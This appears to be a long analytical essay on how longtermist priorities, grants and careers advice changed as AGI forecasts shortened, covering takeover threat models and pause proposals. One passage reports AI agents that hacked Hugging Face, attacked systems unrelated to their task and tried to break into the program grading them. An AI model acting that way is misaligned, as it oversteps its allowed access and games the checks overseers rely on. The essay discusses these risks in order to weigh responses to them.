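Only federal policy is useful at every date, though the type of policy matters. A rule that regulators can enforce within months helps in 2027, but a new agency that needs five years to recruit experts does not. Delaney adds that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unlikely to adopt safety rules has a reason to concentrate on later dates, when somebody else will be president.

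Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Few single projects could meet both demands, so it makes more sense to apply them to a whole portfolio. A funder could pay for immediate work on today's models and for a training programme, and keep some money in reserve in case there is a clear warning. An individual can do something similar by choosing a long project that produces useful results each year.

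Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. If no such plan exists, the most valuable work may be to delay superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The priority formula leaves out work on delay because it takes the probability of each date as fixed.

We can extend the earlier example to include delay. Suppose the takeover risk is 30% if AGI comes in 2027 and 20% if it comes in 2035. If a future without a takeover is worth 1 with the early date and 1.4 with the late one, the expected values are 0.70 and 1.12. Postponing AGI from 2027 to 2035 would gain 0.42, whereas the research group's 1.2-point cut in risk gains 0.012. A campaign for delay would need only about a 3% chance of success to do as much good as the research. If the future is worth the same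 at both dates, as MacAskill and Taylor's uncertainty allows, the campaign would need a 12% chance.

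## Which problems longtermists now put first

Longtermists already ranked AI at or near the top of their priorities before GPT-4. Since then, they have mainly changed how much they will give up to work on it and which of its dangers they worry about most. Delaying superintelligence is one of several goals that have moved up their lists.

### Careers advice and grants

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced on 20 March 2025 that the organization would concentrate on helping the arrival of AGI go well. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that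 laws and norms for AGI were not yet settled.

The change meant that 80,000 Hours would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and new articles on other topics would have to meet a much higher standard. It kept its old articles online and continued to list some jobs outside AI, but admitted that it was "taking a bet".

The order of its list had not changed, but it now expected AGI sooner. An adviser can spend this year on nuclear weapons and return to AI later if they expect AGI in thirty years, but they have much less time to spare if they expect it in five.

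Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It said that it wanted to work with more donors, and it kept its existing causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its spending is better evidence of its priorities than its new name. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so AI received roughly a third of the total.

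The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants gives two main reasons for the increase. Transformative AI may come within a few years, and donations may soon rise sharply, in which case organisations will be able to use the money well only if they start growing now. Coefficient Giving also makes decisions faster than it used to. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Fast decisions on sums like these will probably produce more failures, which is worth accepting only if AGI is near.

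### What effective altruists told the surveys

Surveys of effective altruists can help to show whether GPT-4 changed people's minds as well as budgets, although many effective altruists are not longtermists.

In the *EA Survey 2019 Series*, more respondents named global poverty as a top priority than any other cause, with climate change second and AI third. Moss and Schmiess found in another survey from before GPT-4 that AI had been gaining support since 2015 and global poverty had been losing it. By 2022, AI and global poverty had the highest ratings, with biosecurity close behind (Jamie E and Moss 2024, in *EA Survey*). That year 37.6% of respondents gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause, and 21% to a cause that mainly helps people in the near term.

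In a 2023 follow-up survey, Jamie E and Moss asked respondents how they would divide resources among causes. On average, respondents gave 29.7% to global health and 23.2% to AI. About 1,850 people answered the *EA Survey 2024*, in which only AI and animal welfare had risen in priority since 2022.

AI's rise therefore continued a trend that began several years before ChatGPT. GPT-4 may have kept the trend going, but it can't easily explain why animal welfare rose too. A change in who answered the surveys may be part of the explanation. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* finds that how involved people are in effective altruism predicts their priorities far better than anything else does. If less involved people stopped answering, the averages would move even if nobody had changed their mind. The latest of these surveys is from 2024, so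 none covers the period in which forecasts moved most.

### From extinction to other lasting harms

Longtermists used to concentrate on extinction, and MacAskill has done the most to argue for a longer list of dangers.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into about a decade. At that speed, the three years between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima would take less than four months. Governments would have to deal with new weapons, AI-assisted coups, claims to resources in space and AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, while still making decisions at human speed. Aligned AI would help with these problems but not solve them all, and some early decisions might be irreversible.

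MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025) make a more general argument. They treat the value of the future as the product of two numbers:

value = S × F

In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best that people could achieve. Multiplying these gives the future an expected value of 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise that to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving the chance of survival at 80% but making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much.

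The conclusion depends on F being low. The smaller of the two numbers has more room for improvement, so someone who thinks a surviving humanity would achieve 90% of what is possible should still put survival first. MacAskill thinks F is low because a single moral mistake could lose most of the value. For example, if most future minds are digital and can suffer, a society that treats them as property might be terrible even if its human citizens are happy.

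Nobody can raise either number to its maximum, so comparing small changes is more useful. In the illustration, adding one percentage point to S is worth 0.001, and adding one to F is worth 0.008. Work on survival is still better if the same effort would add more than eight times as many points to S as to F. That is quite possible, because researchers can test whether a model escapes its restrictions, but people do not agree on what the best future would contain.

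In *Effective Altruism in the Age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill urged effective altruists to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. Some replied that the movement was already doing a great deal of good through its existing work, noting that GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill answered that the best priorities before a period of enormous change are unlikely to remain the best during it. This is a good reason to keep looking for new causes, but not to assume that any particular new one is better than malaria nets.

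### Why extinction gets less attention

In May 2026, Michelle Hutchinson, who has worked in effective altruism since its early years, asked why longtermists now talked so much about a small group using AI to seize power. Few of them had justified this new focus by appealing to the very long run.

She found some good reasons for it. Ten years ago it seemed possible that AI would never understand human goals, but today's models can usually work out what people want from a short, vague request. AI has also progressed slowly enough for a few people to see what control of superintelligence would bring them and plan for it, but perhaps too fast for governments to stop them. And the US government has become more hostile to safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

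Hutchinson also suspected that some of the causes had little to do with evidence. The upheaval on OpenAI's board made the ambitions of AI companies more vivid. Many newer allies in AI safety do not especially care about the distant future and find dictatorship more plausible than extinction, so longtermists have an incentive to emphasise the risk of dictatorship.

She was doubtful mainly because the effects of most actions fade within centuries, whereas extinction is permanent. AGI might let a dictator live forever, but new technology has often brought down whoever was in power. She decided to give risks other than extinction somewhat more weight than before, though she worried that she was partly following a fashion.

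MacAskill replied that AI takeover is mostly not an extinction risk in the relevant sense. Keeping humanity alive would use almost none of a superintelligence's resources, so even a slight reason to do so might be enough, and AI would settle other planets whether or not people survived. He put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever reaching the stars at less than 1%. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at above 50%, though lower if the change also has to be predictable.

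This reply counts against focusing narrowly on extinction, but not against focusing on AI takeover. A galaxy full of machines pursuing worthless goals would count as survival by MacAskill's measure, but it would still be a catastrophe. On this view, what matters is who or what controls the future, and an AI takeover could settle that as permanently as a human takeover.

MacAskill also reported a survey from the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, which produced this ranking:

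1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned AI that seeks power
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with how to govern a world that has AGI
5. Biological risk

AI's character, AI's welfare and rights, trade with distant civilisations that we can never contact, and the governance of space ranked lower. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of the summit. The question also asked where they would put one more highly capable person, so somebody who thought AI takeover was the larger risk could have ranked it second because many people already work on it.

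### The case for keeping AI takeover first

Hutchinson wrote before the incidents of summer 2026, which weaken the claim that alignment is going well. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* how they attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. He fears that a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Agents like these may understand what people want and still do something else. Paul Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

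Progress on AI safety could make human power grabs a higher priority, because a would-be dictator needs an AI that obeys. Suppose there is a 30% chance that developers lose control of superintelligence and, if they keep control, a 25% chance that a small group uses it to seize power. The chance of an AI takeover is then 30%, and the chance of a human one is 17.5%. If safety research cuts the first risk to 10%, the second rises to 22.5%, because obedient AI is more likely to be available. The total risk still falls from 47.5% to 32.5%, but power grabs become the larger remaining danger.

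These numbers are invented, but they help explain why people who expect alignment to succeed worry more about dictators. A human dictator would probably want other people to survive, which is another reason to consider an AI takeover worse.

The best argument for working on AI-enabled power grabs rather than AI takeover is that they are more neglected. MacAskill guesses that effective altruists and the AI safety community put 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled power grabs. If every doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the value of one more person is proportional to the size of the problem divided by the number of people already working on it. With a tenfold difference in effort, AI takeover would have to be more than ten times as large a problem for one more person to do more good there.

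I think this justifies moving some people to the study of power grabs, but not treating power grabs as the greater danger. A small field can run out of good projects or experienced managers long before it reaches the size of a larger one. Some measures also help with both dangers, such as protecting employees who report their company's secret activities.

### Proposals to gain time

Slowing AI down would allow more time to prepare for either kind of takeover. The AI Futures Project made this case in *AI 2040*, a long scenario published on 9 July 2026. The organization expects a race to end in extinction or, if the companies manage to align their AI, in a tiny group controlling the world's only superintelligences.

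The AI Futures Project recommends a course it calls "Plan A", but does not predict that it will happen. The plan begins with an agreement between the United States and China in 2029. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They then improve their systems slowly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it.

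*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further. Its draft agreement, known in this debate as "Plan S", would halt dangerous advances until development could continue safely, while letting people go on using today's safe applications.

By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the agreement in their Plan A scenario. They therefore called for companies to pause or drastically slow frontier development immediately. They argued that companies were not on track to align such a system, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it.

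Christiano's proposal is narrower. According to Constantin, he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which would take months, possibly a year. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company later had to slow down for safety, a rival that had stolen its methods could race ahead. Christiano admits few people share this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the message as a call to pause until both security and alignment are ready.

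Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September he argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to have opposed the 2023 open letter and to support a slowdown now.

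*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would start with 14 days, as an experiment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would gain:

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
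|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These medians come from a model with wide uncertainty and assume that companies apply the waiting period throughout. Even the longer period gains far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and thinks the driver has offered to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

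### Objections to a pause

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland shares this concern but favors a pause. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough. He proposes that the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

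Lifland's plan gives up some of the lead before China has agreed to anything. The loss is smaller if Christiano is right about security, because a lead that spies can steal is worth much less. But theft also makes a pause less effective, since a rival could keep working with what it had already stolen. Better security should therefore come first, or at least start at the same time.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the longer plans. Governments would have to find secret projects, and any agreement might collapse. Plan A tries to address this with openness, since countries that can see each other's research can spot cheating more easily. But openness would also let dozens of companies learn how to build systems close to the frontier, so if the agreement failed after five years, the race could restart with more competitors. Under Plan S, fewer companies would have caught up, but the world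 might be no better prepared than when the halt began.

Who sets the pace also matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the idea that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. This is a good argument for putting governments in charge of a slowdown, but not for opposing one.

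Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about how much a short one would achieve. MacAskill suggests that extending an intelligence explosion from six months to a year may do as much good as extending it from one decade to two, and would be much easier. A critic replied that this may be wrong if humanity has to solve several problems at once. In the critic's example, the chance of solving one problem after x years of delay is

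f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

That chance is 50% with no delay, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the first decade helps twice as much as the second. If there are four independent problems and failing at any of them ruins the future, the chance of success is f(x)⁴:

| Delay | One problem solved | All four solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 59% |
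| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

Now the second decade of a pause helps slightly more than the first. So someone who thinks a good future requires success on alignment, power, digital minds and many other problems should want a long pause. A short pause is more promising for someone who worries mainly about one problem.

A pause would also delay AI's benefits, and people would die as a result. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects these diseases to cause 500,000 deaths in 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow.

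The difference is 1.15 million lives a year. But if an AI takeover would kill everyone, lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, equal to about 70 years of that difference. The comparison leaves out everything else AI might cure, and a takeover might spare most people. It still suggests that a pause would be worthwhile even if it greatly delayed medical progress, provided it reduced the risk by at least a few percentage points.

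Supporters of Plan A also deny that the benefits would have to wait until 2040. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes their scenario, in which the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. Those figures are part of a story, but the supporters are right that a ban on superintelligence need not prevent people from using weaker AI to develop drugs.

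### Biological risk, animals and global health

Biological risk remains near the top of longtermists' priorities. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, almost as fast as its AI grants. AI that can help design a pathogen makes this work more urgent, and better detection of outbreaks would be useful even if AGI took decades. 80,000 Hours still advises people on biosecurity where AI affects it.

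Nuclear security has done worse. Effective altruists rated it lower in 2024 than in 2020, and 80,000 Hours suggested that somebody else might start an advice service for nuclear careers that don't involve AI. The approach of AGI has not made nuclear war less likely, and an arms race over AI could make it more likely.

For animal welfare, the effect of a nearer AGI depends on how quickly the work gets results. Companies can carry out a promise to stop caging hens within a few years, so campaigns for such promises remain worthwhile on most AGI forecasts. A forty-year campaign to change public attitudes is less promising if AGI may transform farming, or lock in today's attitudes, before the campaign succeeds. Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants for farm animal welfare, and the surveys suggest that effective altruists have also become more interested in the cause.

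Global health has gained money as well, so at Coefficient Giving, at least, AI has not displaced funding for the world's poorest people. The funder had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, then raised this to $1 billion in July. On 30 November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced another $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria.

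The case for malaria nets depends more on deaths before 2050 than on the panel's forecast that AI may remove most of the problem by then. If deaths from the three diseases fall in a straight line from the 2023 figure, about 32 million people will die of them between 2027 and 2050 even with rapid AI progress, compared with 48 million if progress is slow. Most of the deaths in the slow case would therefore happen in the rapid case too, and nets could prevent some of them now.

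Many panellists also doubted that new treatments would be enough, because poverty and weak health systems already prevent patients from getting existing ones. Malaria still killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, although prevention and treatment are cheap. The panel expected rapid AI progress to raise growth more in rich countries than in poor ones.

If AGI is nearer, global health work should therefore change more than it shrinks. Saving a child's life next year is as valuable as ever, and the child may live to benefit from better medicine. A research programme that would produce a vaccine in 2045 is easier to question, because AI might find one sooner. ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has also offered $10–30 million for research and policy to help people in poorer countries benefit from AI.

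### The danger of betting on one forecast

When 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy, some readers worried that it might spend years telling people to prepare for AGI, only for AI to stop improving at a level that was impressive but did not transform the world. People might then stop trusting the organisation on AI and every other subject. 80,000 Hours replied that a broad approach also had risks, since it would fail to tell people what the organisation believed and would miss opportunities on the problem it considered most pressing.

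One reader suggested that 80,000 Hours set a rule for returning to a wider range of causes, for example if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a chosen test by 2030. The organisation said it would look for signs that its strategy was failing but would need strong reasons to change it. Published conditions would be better, because an organisation that has hired staff and built its reputation around AGI will find it easy to explain away a missed forecast.

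A bet that is sensible for one organisation can be a mistake if every organisation makes it. 80,000 Hours could leave animal careers to Animal Advocacy Careers and general advice to Probably Good because those organisations existed. If all three had turned to AGI at once, nobody would have been left to help people who wanted to work on something else. Coefficient Giving spreads its bets internally, with one team planning for transformative AI within the next few years while its other AI teams prepare for a range of dates.

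Spreading grants across causes gives less protection if all the money comes from the same source. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that as much as $40 billion a year in new giving depended on two AI companies going public. One of them, Anthropic, has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several of the largest existing donors are also heavily exposed to AI. One commenter put the chance of such a crash at 10% or somewhat higher.

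One argument is that a crash might not matter much, because AI safety grants would be less urgent if AI had stalled. That is partly true of grants aimed at 2027. But researchers preparing for 2040 would lose their funding just as their forecast came to look right, and a crash would not reduce the need for malaria nets.
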